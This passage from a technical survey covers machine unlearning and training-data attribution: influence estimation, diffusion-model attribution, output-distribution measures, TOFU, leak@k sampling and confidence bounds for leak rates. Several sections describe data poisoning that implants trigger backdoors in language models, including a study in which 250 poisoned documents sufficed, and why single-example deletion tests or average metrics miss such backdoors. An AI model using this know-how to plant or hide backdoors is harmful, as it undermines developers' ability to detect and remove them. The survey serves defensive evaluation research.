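To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual and predicted losses. When they removed 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. These results measure the effects of removing groups of examples, since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. The predictions got worse as the removed share rose towards 20%, because the linear approximation is accurate only for small changes to the original dataset.

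Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. This took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but it would be impractical for a large pre-trained model. The training procedure also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights $w_i$, and many standard procedures do not. Training for a few hundred steps first and using the result as the starting point usually fixes this, but the method then cannot measure the effect of data from those early steps.

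MAGIC is therefore most practical for examples added during fine-tuning. Its target is also stricter than a deletion request requires, because a reference model retrained with different random choices would be just as acceptable for deletion.

### A model that only counts

One of the simplest generative models is a table of counts. Given a prompt, it looks up every training example with that prompt and picks one of their answers at random. Suppose a prompt occurs in four of 1,000,000 training examples, and one of its answers appears in only one of those four. Given that prompt, the model produces that answer 25% of the time.

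Deleting the one pair that contains the answer leaves three pairs with this prompt, so the answer's probability given this prompt falls from 25% to 0. However, the joint distribution of prompts and answers over the whole dataset barely changes. The deleted pair had a probability of 1/1,000,000, which is now spread over all the other pairs. The total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.000001.

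The two results agree because the prompt makes up only four millionths of the data, so a change of one quarter in its answers is a change of one millionth overall. But the deleted answer is much easier to detect with this prompt than by sampling from the whole distribution. An evaluator who sampled prompts and answers from the original joint distribution would expect to see the deleted pair about once in a million samples. An evaluator who gave the original model this prompt 20 times would have only a $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, chance of missing the answer. A general comparison of output quality before and after unlearning is therefore almost useless for checking a single deletion.

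In the counting model, a trigger is a prompt that occurs only in poisoned pairs. If one poisoned pair contains the trigger, the model always responds to it with the planted answer. Deleting that pair leaves no examples with this prompt, so the model has no answer and its designer has to choose a fallback.

| Examples with the prompt | Examples deleted | Change in the joint distribution | Probability of the answer for this prompt |
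|---|---|---|---|
| 4, one with the answer | 1 | 0.000001 | 25% → 0 |
| 1, with the planted answer | 1 | 0.000001 | 100% → nothing to count |
| 250, all with the planted answer | 1 | 0.000001 | 100% → 100% |
| 250, all with the planted answer | 250 | 0.00025 | 100% → nothing to count |

With 250 copies of the poison, removing any single copy has zero effect on the triggered answer, although together the copies cause the whole backdoor. An evaluator who tested them one at a time would conclude that all of them were harmless. Adding up the individual effects gives the same wrong result. Every derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$ in MAGIC's formula is zero in this example, so its linear approximation would predict that deleting all 250 poisons changes nothing. Ilyas and Engstrom's tests do not reveal this problem because they use random subsets, and randomly chosen examples rarely duplicate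 one another's effect so completely.

### Where neural networks depart from the counts

Unlike the counting model, which treats every prompt as unrelated to the others, a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it generalises between them. If a customer's address appears once under one question and five more times in differently worded documents, deleting the first example may barely change the answer. A deletion can also affect prompts the evaluator did not think to test. When a network receives a trigger it has never seen, it still produces an answer, based on what it learned from similar inputs. A language model also normally assigns at least a tiny probability to every possible token, so even the retrained reference will rarely give a deleted answer a probability of exactly zero.

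Generalisation can also keep a network from learning an example. A counting model reproduces an answer after seeing it once, but a network may not learn a rare example from one exposure, especially if the rest of the data supports a different answer. The example's leave-one-out effect may then be close to zero because the network never learned it.

A photograph on the web often exists in many copies, with different crops, sizes and captions. If only the copy that the photographer listed is deleted, the model can still learn nearly the same thing from the others. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) describes memorisation as the special case in which a few nearly identical training images are responsible for a generated one. It cites OpenAI's finding that removing duplicates from the training data of its image generator DALL·E 2 greatly reduced memorisation.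 An evaluator should therefore search for near-copies before measuring the effect of a deletion. If the request covers only one copy, the retrained reference model will still have trained on the others.

### Single images and groups in diffusion models

Researchers can start two diffusion models from the same random noise and compare the images they generate. Dai and Gifford (2023) used this in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* to study how an image would have looked without part of the training data. To avoid retraining for every removal, they trained several diffusion models on overlapping parts of the dataset and averaged their noise estimates at each step. To remove an example, they dropped every model that had trained on it and generated the image again from the same noise. They assigned the training data so that the remaining models had together seen every other example.

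Dai and Gifford's main check removed whole classes of handwritten digits. The generated image changed to a different digit 93% of the time when they removed the digit it originally showed, and 43% of the time when they removed some other digit. Each removal left only four of the ensemble's seven models, and they acknowledge that the smaller ensemble may explain some of these changes. An evaluator using this method would need to measure how much the images change when the same number of models are dropped without completely removing the example.

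The method became more informative at a larger scale. For *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Dai and Gifford trained 23 such ensembles, most with 22 models each, on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated image, they removed each source in turn and recorded the largest change. This change shrank on average as the training sets grew. In the ensembles for digits, clothing and everyday objects, a source was a single image, so those results show the effect of one example. For faces and artworks, a source was all the images of one celebrity or by one artist, so those results show the effect of a group of examples.

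In an ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical, pixel for pixel, whichever source Dai and Gifford removed. They had sorted the 59,984 training images into 190 sources of about 316 images each, so no single source was necessary for those 14 images. As with the 250 poisons, removing several sources together may still change an image that no single removal changes, but they did not test this.

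These results also suggest that a training image's resemblance to a generated image is weak evidence of its influence, at least when the model was trained on many similar examples. With 8,192 training digits, some training images closely resembled a generated one, but removing them made no visible difference to it.

It is less certain how far the findings apply to an ordinary diffusion model. To compare their method with retraining, Dai and Gifford trained 384 models on a set of 384 images, leaving out a different image each time. They then compared the eight most influential images for each generated picture with the eight that looked most like it. The two lists overlapped for 272 of 1,024 pictures when they measured influence by dropping models from the ensemble, and for 283 when they measured it by retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. This shows that both methods agree with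 visual similarity about equally often, but not that they pick the same training images.

#### Following the denoising steps

Georgiev and colleagues measure a training example's influence at individual steps as a model generates an image. At each step, they consider all the finished images that the model could still produce from the current noisy one. Their influence score estimates how much adding the example to the training data changes the model's ability to remove noise from those images. Steps count down from 1,000 to the final image. For one picture of a horse, the share of possible finished images that showed a horse rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500, so the training examples with the most influence at those steps are the most relevant to the horse. The same training image can push the result towards the final picture early on and away from it later.

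Each score is for a single training example, but Georgiev and colleagues tested the scores on groups. For each of 50 generated images, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores and retrained the model. They used the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300, sampled 5,000 finished images and compared these with samples from the original model. Removing the high-scoring images changed the results more than removing the images that looked most similar to the generated image. This is good evidence that the high-scoring images are influential as a group, but a method could pass this test even if its scores for individual images were quite inaccurate.

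#### Removing 1,000 images

Many attribution methods for diffusion models estimate how the removal of an example would change the training loss on a generated image. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object that two models can have nearly the same loss on an image and still generate very different images from the same noise. Their score, DAS, estimates the difference between the models' noise predictions instead:

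$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta\setminus z}(x_t,t)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the generated image with the noise of step $t$ added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the original model's noise estimate and $\epsilon_{\theta\setminus z}$ is the estimate of a model trained without $z$. To check the idea, Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 random images from a training set of 5,000, retrained the model and regenerated 60 images. The visible change in each image correlated more strongly with the difference in noise estimates (0.485) than with the difference in loss (0.257).

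They then removed the 1,000 images that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and generated new images from the same random seeds as before. They compared DAS with two earlier gradient-based methods, D-TRAK and TRAK. On a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, the distance between the old and new images was 10.58 for DAS, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK. The median similarity of the images' CLIP features was 0.71 for DAS, 0.77 for D-TRAK and 0.84 for TRAK. DAS is therefore better at finding a set of training images that affects what the model generates. But 1,000 images are a fifth of the training data, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of deleting one image.

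Predicting the exact size of an effect is harder. Lin and colleagues took images generated by a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 and compared their predicted losses with their actual losses after retraining on random subsets. The rank correlation was about 0.24 for DAS and 0.16 for D-TRAK. These scores may help a developer decide which images to inspect, but they are too inaccurate to replace a retrained reference model.

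#### Response trajectories

A single score can also mix up different kinds of influence. For a generated watercolour of a dog, one training image may have contributed the dog and another the watercolour style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues try to separate these influences with a method called CADT in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (2026). At several denoising steps, CADT gives the model the same noisy image under two conditions, one with the feature of interest and one with a replacement, and records how the model's internal representations differ. It does this for the generated image and every training image, then ranks the training images by how closely the size and direction of their differences match those of the generated image across the steps.

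In one test, the model was trained only on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and then had to generate red triangles. The training image that CADT ranked first had the right shape 91.2% of the time and the right colour 90.8% of the time. D-TRAK's top-ranked image almost always had the right colour but never the right shape. The task was much harder with paintings in five styles, where CADT's top-ranked image matched the style in 90% of cases but the object in only 30%.

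In another test, closer to data poisoning, the researchers labelled some pictures of animals as plants before training, then tried to trace generated plants back to the training images that influenced them. Among the five highest-ranked images, CADT had a precision of 38.3% for the mislabelled animals and 95.5% for genuine plants, while D-TRAK reached 35.7% and 84.1%. Both methods were much worse at tracing the mislabelled images, which a developer would most want to find, and CADT's advantage on them was small.

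All these figures measure whether the highest-ranked images share a feature with the generated one, not whether the generated image would change if they were removed from the training data. Dai and Gifford's results show that the two can differ. CADT's paper also derives a leave-one-out formula, but the formula removes an image's description from the comparison without changing the trained model, so it does not estimate the effect of leaving that image out of training.

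### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Single images matter less as a training set grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a larger dataset also dilutes poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens. The attack worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

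At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training tokens. The pattern was similar when the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

The counting model helps explain why the extra text made so little difference. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they provide no competing examples of what should follow it. With the handwritten digits, by contrast, a larger training set contains many more images that can substitute for the missing one. However, the counting model would learn the backdoor from one document, while the language models needed somewhere between 100 and 250.

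The 250 documents produce this effect together, and the study did not measure what happens when one is missing. The behaviour is also narrow. Gibberish is easy to recognise, and a model may learn to produce it more readily than to insert a subtle flaw into code or drop its safety training. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number of documents needed stays constant for such behaviours and for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

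The result still changes how an evaluator should interpret the identified fraction $\gamma$ when the developer retrains without the known poisons. Finding 80% of 500 poisons leaves 100, which was enough to replant the backdoor in Goel and colleagues' image classifier but did not reliably do so in these language models. Finding 80% of 2,000 leaves 400, and the retrained language model will probably learn the backdoor again. A test of partial removal in a language model should therefore report the number of poisons left in the data as well as the fraction found.

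## Measures and sample sizes for comparing output distributions

An evaluator can't examine a generative model's whole output distribution, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens. The evaluator therefore draws samples from the unlearned model and from a reference, or looks up the probabilities of a few chosen outputs, and reduces the difference to a number. Every such number leaves out some information, which matters a great deal for unlearning because the behaviour that the developer wants to remove is often rare.

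### Distances between sets of images

The usual measure for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). The evaluator runs every image through Inception, an image classifier, and records 2,048 features from one of its last layers. If the two sets of images have feature means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

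The first term grows as the average features move apart, and the second grows as their spread and correlations differ more. Nothing else affects the result, so different distributions can score the same. Suppose that, on one feature, the images from one generator follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, while half the images from another have the value −1 and half have +1. The means and variances match, so the FID on this feature is zero. FID also misses differences that Inception's features don't capture. Inception learned to classify photographs by the kind of object they show, so its features may barely change when a generator replaces one particular person with a similar one.

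A rare behaviour can almost vanish in the average. Suppose a backdoor affects 0.1% of a generator's images and shifts them by 20 units along a feature direction that otherwise has a variance of 1, with the spread inside each group unchanged. The overall mean moves by $0.001\times 20=0.02$, and the variance rises to $1+0.001\times 0.999\times 400\approx 1.40$. In one dimension, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, so it rises by

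$$0.02^2+\left(\sqrt{1.40}-1\right)^2\approx 0.034.$$

Shifting every image by 0.18 units would produce the same FID, and probably nobody would notice the shift. Sampling error can also be much larger than 0.034. If all 2,048 features had unit variance, the first term of the formula would average $2\times 2{,}048/10{,}000\approx 0.41$ by chance for two sets of 10,000 images from the same generator.

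The evaluator can fix this by comparing images only for the relevant prompts. If every prompt contains the trigger, every image has shifted by 20 units, and the FID is 400. The counting model had the same contrast between one prompt and the whole distribution.

Kernel distances compare more than means and covariances. A kernel $k$ scores the similarity of two images. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

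$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent images from one set and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. With a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity score falls off smoothly with distance, MMD is zero only if the feature distributions are identical. In practice the evaluator has to choose how quickly it falls off, and a bad choice can make a real difference too small to detect.

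The kernel inception distance (KID) is the squared MMD on Inception features with the kernel $k(x,y)=(x^\top y/2048+1)^3$. Its usual estimate is unbiased, so two sets of images from the same generator score zero on average, however small the sets are. This makes KID a better choice than FID when the evaluator has only a few hundred images. But KID with this kernel compares only the averages of products of up to three features, so it is zero for two distributions that share those averages, even if they differ in other ways.

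Neither measure reliably detects rare behaviour. If only a share $p$ of a generator's outputs changes, the squared MMD is $p^2$ times its value for the changed outputs alone. If one image in a thousand changes, that factor is one millionth.

### Training a classifier to tell the outputs apart

In a classifier two-sample test, the evaluator labels each output with the model that produced it, trains a classifier on some of these outputs and tests it on the rest. If the models have the same output distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% accuracy on average. This method needs no kernel and works for text as well as images.

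The best accuracy any classifier can reach is $(1+\text{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance. For the backdoor that affects 0.1% of images, TV is about 0.001 and the best accuracy is 50.05%. The evaluator would need about four million held-out images for that accuracy to lie two standard errors above 50%. It is more promising to inspect the individual outputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to one model, since an image with a planted logo may be easy to recognise even if it hardly affects the average.

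A classifier may fail to distinguish the two sets of outputs only because it is weak. If it succeeds, the evaluator still has to find out which difference it used, since that difference may be harmless, such as slightly longer captions.

### Comparing the probabilities of text

A language model provides exact probabilities for the next token, so the evaluator can compare two models without sampling. Let $P$ and $Q$ be their next-token distributions after the same text and $M=(P+Q)/2$ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

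$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible token.

Suppose the reference model would never begin an answer with a customer's income, while the unlearned model does so 2% of the time and otherwise behaves identically. The divergence at that token is about 0.01, but averaging it over a 50-token answer in which nothing else differs reduces it to 0.0002. The evaluator should therefore report the divergence at the tokens that carry the secret as well as the average. Even then, the comparison covers only the texts the evaluator supplied, and misses the same information when it is worded differently.

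Measures of text quality can also mislead. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a second language model, and unigram entropy measures the variety of its words. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that simple untrained programs matched or beat trained diffusion language models on both scores while producing ungrammatical word lists or repeating loops. Good scores after unlearning are therefore weak evidence that the model still writes sensible text, so evaluators should also read some samples.

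### TOFU and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The TOFU benchmark compares distributions across questions. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then has to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning, so retraining a reference model without the removed authors takes little compute.

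For each question $q$ in the forget set, the evaluator computes a truth ratio,

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

$\mathcal A$ is a set of five false answers, and $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer. The exponents correct for answer length. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the original wording specifically. If the false answers have an average length-adjusted probability of 0.1 and the paraphrase has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still gives the true answer four times the average probability of the false ones.

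The evaluator then has one set of truth ratios from the unlearned model and another from the retrained reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions,

$$D=\sup_r\left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(r)-F_{\text{retrained}}(r)\right|.$$

For example, if 60% of one model's ratios and 45% of the other's are below 0.5, $D$ is at least 0.15. TOFU's "forget quality" is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as $D$ if both sets came from the same distribution. Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that a model passes if $p>0.1$.

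The p-value falls when the models differ in any way. For a Llama 3 model, Lizzo and Heck report a p-value of $2\times10^{-15}$ before unlearning and $1\times10^{-22}$ after gradient ascent, which also reduced the model's utility score to zero. After NPO, it was 0.029. Of the seven methods they tested, only UNLEARN, which they developed, passed, with a p-value of 0.257.

Whether a method passes depends heavily on the number of questions. By the standard formula, a gap of up to about 0.09 passes when the forget set has 400 questions (20 authors), and a gap of up to about 0.27 passes when it has 40 (two authors). A method may therefore pass the smaller task only because the test has too little data to detect a difference. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference, but it does not show that the models are equivalent. It would be better to report $D$ with a confidence interval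 and state in advance how large a gap is acceptable.

The test also pools the ratios from all questions, ignoring which question each ratio came from. An unlearned model could retain one author's birthplace and do unusually badly on another's, and its distribution of ratios could still match the reference.

### Comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones

TOFU normally compares one unlearned model with one reference, but the formal condition for a deletion request concerns all the models that randomness in training could produce. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS tested this condition more directly. The 1,121 teams had to take a model that guesses age from face photographs and make it forget some people's photographs, using no more than about a fifth of the time that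 retraining takes.

The organisers ran each submission 512 times with different random seeds and compared the resulting models with 512 retrained models. For each forget-set photograph, they recorded a rescaled version of the probability that each model gave to the correct age class. They tried many simple rules for guessing whether a value came from an unlearned or a retrained model. Some rules used two cut-offs instead of one because some unlearning methods produce values that cluster unusually tightly in the middle.

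Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ for that photograph is the largest value, over all the rules, of

$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}.$$

With $\delta=0$, a rule that is wrong 40% of the time on each kind of model gives $\hat\varepsilon\approx0.4$, while one that is wrong 10% of the time gives about 2.2. The organisers grouped the estimates into bins 0.5 wide and halved the points for each higher bin, so a photograph with the second estimate would earn a sixteenth of the points of one with the first. They averaged the points over the forget set, then multiplied the average by two ratios of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's, one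 for the retained data and one for the test data.

This is much more informative than the gap in average forget-set accuracy, which was probably the most common measure at the time. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues found that methods with similar accuracy gaps could have very different forgetting scores. But the competition's measure reduces each model's response to one number per photograph and uses only simple cut-offs, so a low $\hat\varepsilon$ does not rule out a difference that a better test would find.

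This evaluation also takes a lot of compute. The most careful version in the later analysis used 1,024 new models of each kind and repeated the comparison 20 times, which required more than 20,000 retrained models. Versions that reduced compute by reusing models ranked the unlearning methods in nearly the same order, except for the one that used the least compute. That version, which the competition had used, started every unlearning run from the same original model and underrated one method that adds no noise of its own.

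An evaluator could adapt the procedure to small fine-tuned language models by replacing the class probability with the log-probability of a forget-set answer.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

Suppose an unlearned model reveals a customer's address in 2% of its sampled answers to a question. Greedy decoding will probably give a harmless answer every time, but a user who samples 64 independent answers has a $1-0.98^{64}\approx73\%$ chance of seeing the address at least once.

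Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested how often this happens. They sampled 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question from several unlearned models. Some pairs of methods had identical scores under greedy decoding but clearly different distributions of sampled answers. They also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that unlearning had worked, yet for 38% of the questions the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The actual probability may be lower than 10% for some of these questions, because the bound also depends on how many answers the evaluator sampled. For example, 28 answers without a leak still give a 95% upper bound of just over 10%.

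Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what repeated attempts reveal. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ sampled answers to a question, their measure is

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right].$$

When each answer either leaks or does not, this is the probability of at least one leak. To estimate it, they sampled $n=200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of them leak, the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain a leak is

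$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This gives a steadier estimate than drawing $k$ answers once and recording the worst, because it uses all 200.

On TOFU, an answer counted as a leak if another model judged that it implied the true answer. The results below are averages over questions for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
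| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting is too strong, given the scores of the retrained reference. That model was never trained on the authors in the test questions, so its 62.2% with 128 answers must come from lucky guesses and scoring errors. NPO scores 3.7 points above the reference with one answer and 12.3 points above it with 128. This is real evidence of remaining knowledge, but much weaker than NPO's 74.5% suggests on its own. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the reference throughout.

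One of their examples shows how easily guessing can look like leakage. The question is which bus route number will replace route 666 in Poland. The correct answer is 669, and a model retrained without the news article gave that answer in the worst of 64 attempts.

RULE repeatedly samples the current model's answers and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. A leakage rate of 4.1% after 128 attempts is excellent if the aim is to suppress the answers. It is a poor result for a deletion request, because a model that had never trained on the forget-set authors would guess correctly far more often.

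Making a model's output less random does not always reduce leakage. Scholten and colleagues added an entropy penalty to NPO to make the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied, and combined it with a rule that switches to greedy decoding when the model is confident. This reduced leakage in their tests. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' comparison, however, NPO with the entropy penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone.

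Sampling settings also affect how much leakage a test finds. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads its choices between likely and unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling restricts the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$. On TOFU, more attempts hardly increased leakage at $p=0.2$, even at a temperature of 1, but they did increase it at $p=1$, even at a temperature of 0.2. Testing with a low top-p therefore excludes most of the outputs in which a leak would appear. The test should use the least restrictive settings that users can choose.

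Repeated sampling does not suit multiple-choice questions, because someone who guesses at random among four options has about a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology from the WMDP benchmark. The model unlearned with NPO scored 26% no matter how many times they sampled, but it had not cleanly forgotten the biology. It chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" more than 90% of the time when they offered that option, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

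### How many trials a claim needs

An evaluator who tries a trigger 100 times and never sees the planted behaviour has not shown that the backdoor is gone. If the true success rate were 3%, a run of 100 clean trials would still happen about 5% of the time. Scholten and colleagues recommend a standard bound for such cases, due to Clopper and Pearson. With $s$ leaks in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $n-s$. When $s=0$, this simplifies to

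$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}\quad\text{for }\alpha=0.05.$$

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A claim that a trigger works less than 0.1% of the time therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a single success.

For scores that vary between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues give a more general bound, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$ to the observed share of answers above a threshold. With 1,024 answers and none above the threshold, this bound is 3.8%, compared with 0.3% for the simpler one. The general bound is much looser because it covers every possible threshold at once. The simpler bound is therefore the better choice when an evaluator can decide beforehand what counts as a leak.

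These bounds apply to a single rate, but backdoor removal usually aims to match the clean-data model's error rate. Distinguishing two rates takes more outputs than ruling out a large one. The evaluator needs about 2,300 triggered outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

#### Samples, prompts and training runs

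The trials in these calculations must be independent draws from the population the claim is about. Three thousand answers to one prompt can support a claim only about that prompt. Suppose 1 in 200 triggered prompts always produces the planted behaviour and the others never do, so the average rate is 0.5%. An evaluator who picks 100 prompts at random and samples 30 answers to each has a 61% chance of missing the behaviour. If the 3,000 answers come from 3,000 different prompts instead, that chance is less than one in a million.

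Training adds a further source of variation, because the same unlearning method may work in one run and fail in the next. If an evaluator tests $T$ unlearned models on $P$ prompts with $K$ answers each, the variance of the average leak rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{sample}}}{TPK}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between training runs and 20 points between prompts. With one model, 50 prompts and 100 answers per prompt, training runs contribute a standard error of 10 points, prompts 2.8 points and sampling at most 0.7 points. Sampling ten times as many answers would barely reduce the total standard error. A claim that one unlearning method is better than another requires several training runs, but variation between runs is irrelevant to the safety of a particular model that a developer plans to release.

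*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), for example, compares two methods of choosing the languages in which to unlearn TOFU facts, with three training orders for each. For Llama, the same method led to less leakage in all three orders. For Aya, this held in two of the three. For Qwen, which method did better depended on the order, so a single run could have favored either one.

Prompts in different languages show the other problem. Lizzo and Heck unlearned TOFU facts from Llama 3 in English. The model then passed the KS test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi in its own script. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found much less leakage across languages. Only 33 of 1,116 responses to translated questions (about 3%) overlapped enough with the true answer to count as leaks, and none were in Hindi.

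The two results do not necessarily conflict. Lizzo and Heck compared probabilities with those of a reference, while *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* counted wording in generated answers. The second test used the two-author forget set, which gave only about 40 questions for each method and language. Even if these were a random sample of possible questions, finding no leaks in 40 would still be consistent with a leak rate of up to 7%. Adversarial prompts in English produced far more leakage in the same study, but they were scored by different rules, so the figures are not directly comparable.

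### Testing the measures themselves

Researchers have responded to the weaknesses of single scores by combining several. MUSE, a benchmark based on news articles and copyrighted books, has six criteria. The unlearned model should not reproduce the forget set word for word, answer questions about its contents or reveal through membership inference that it was trained on that set. It should also perform as well as before on other material, and the method should still work with larger forget sets and a series of deletion requests. The last two criteria matter in practice because a method that handles one request well may badly damage the model after several.

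Using more measures helps only if they track what they are meant to measure. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 measures in *OpenUnlearning*, using Llama-3.2-1B and the 400-question TOFU forget set. They trained 30 models on data containing the relevant facts in varied formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A measure's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a higher knowledge score to a random model from the first group than to a random model from the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

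They then changed about 400 unlearned models in two ways. The first was quantisation, which stores each weight in four bits and adds no information about the forget set. Its robustness score is the measured knowledge before quantisation divided by the measured knowledge after it, capped at 1, so the score falls if forgotten answers come back. The second was further training on the forget set, after which they compared how much the models improved with how much a retrained reference improved.

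| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which reflects how little of the true answer a model needs to complete the rest correctly, did best overall. The truth ratio was the most faithful. Membership inference detected knowledge well in the first test, but its results for unlearned models often changed after quantisation. This is a serious weakness because evaluators use the measure to support privacy claims.

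The robustness scores are not perfectly comparable because, for each measure, Dorna and colleagues kept only the models that the measure had classed as unlearned, so different measures were scored on different models. The results also come from one small language model and one benchmark. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) later repeated the evaluation with 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, was the best measure overall, and a form of ROUGE came second. The KS test was the most faithful, but it and the Jensen–Shannon distance were less robust than the truth ratio. The best measure for one type of model may therefore not be the best for another.

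Rankings of unlearning methods are just as unstable. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU using separate scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. Gradient difference had the highest forgetting score, 0.97, but a privacy score of 0.003, because it had pushed the model far from the behaviour of the retrained reference. The reference itself scored only 0.31 for forgetting. When the three scores were combined with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is very low, gradient difference came last and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, came first. Dorna and colleagues report that other ways of combining the scores produced very different rankings, and they do not claim to have found the right one. Many published comparisons of text unlearning are inconclusive because the best method depends on the measures, how the evaluator combines them, and whether the goal is to match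 a reference or to forget as much as possible.

### Knowledge that returns after further training

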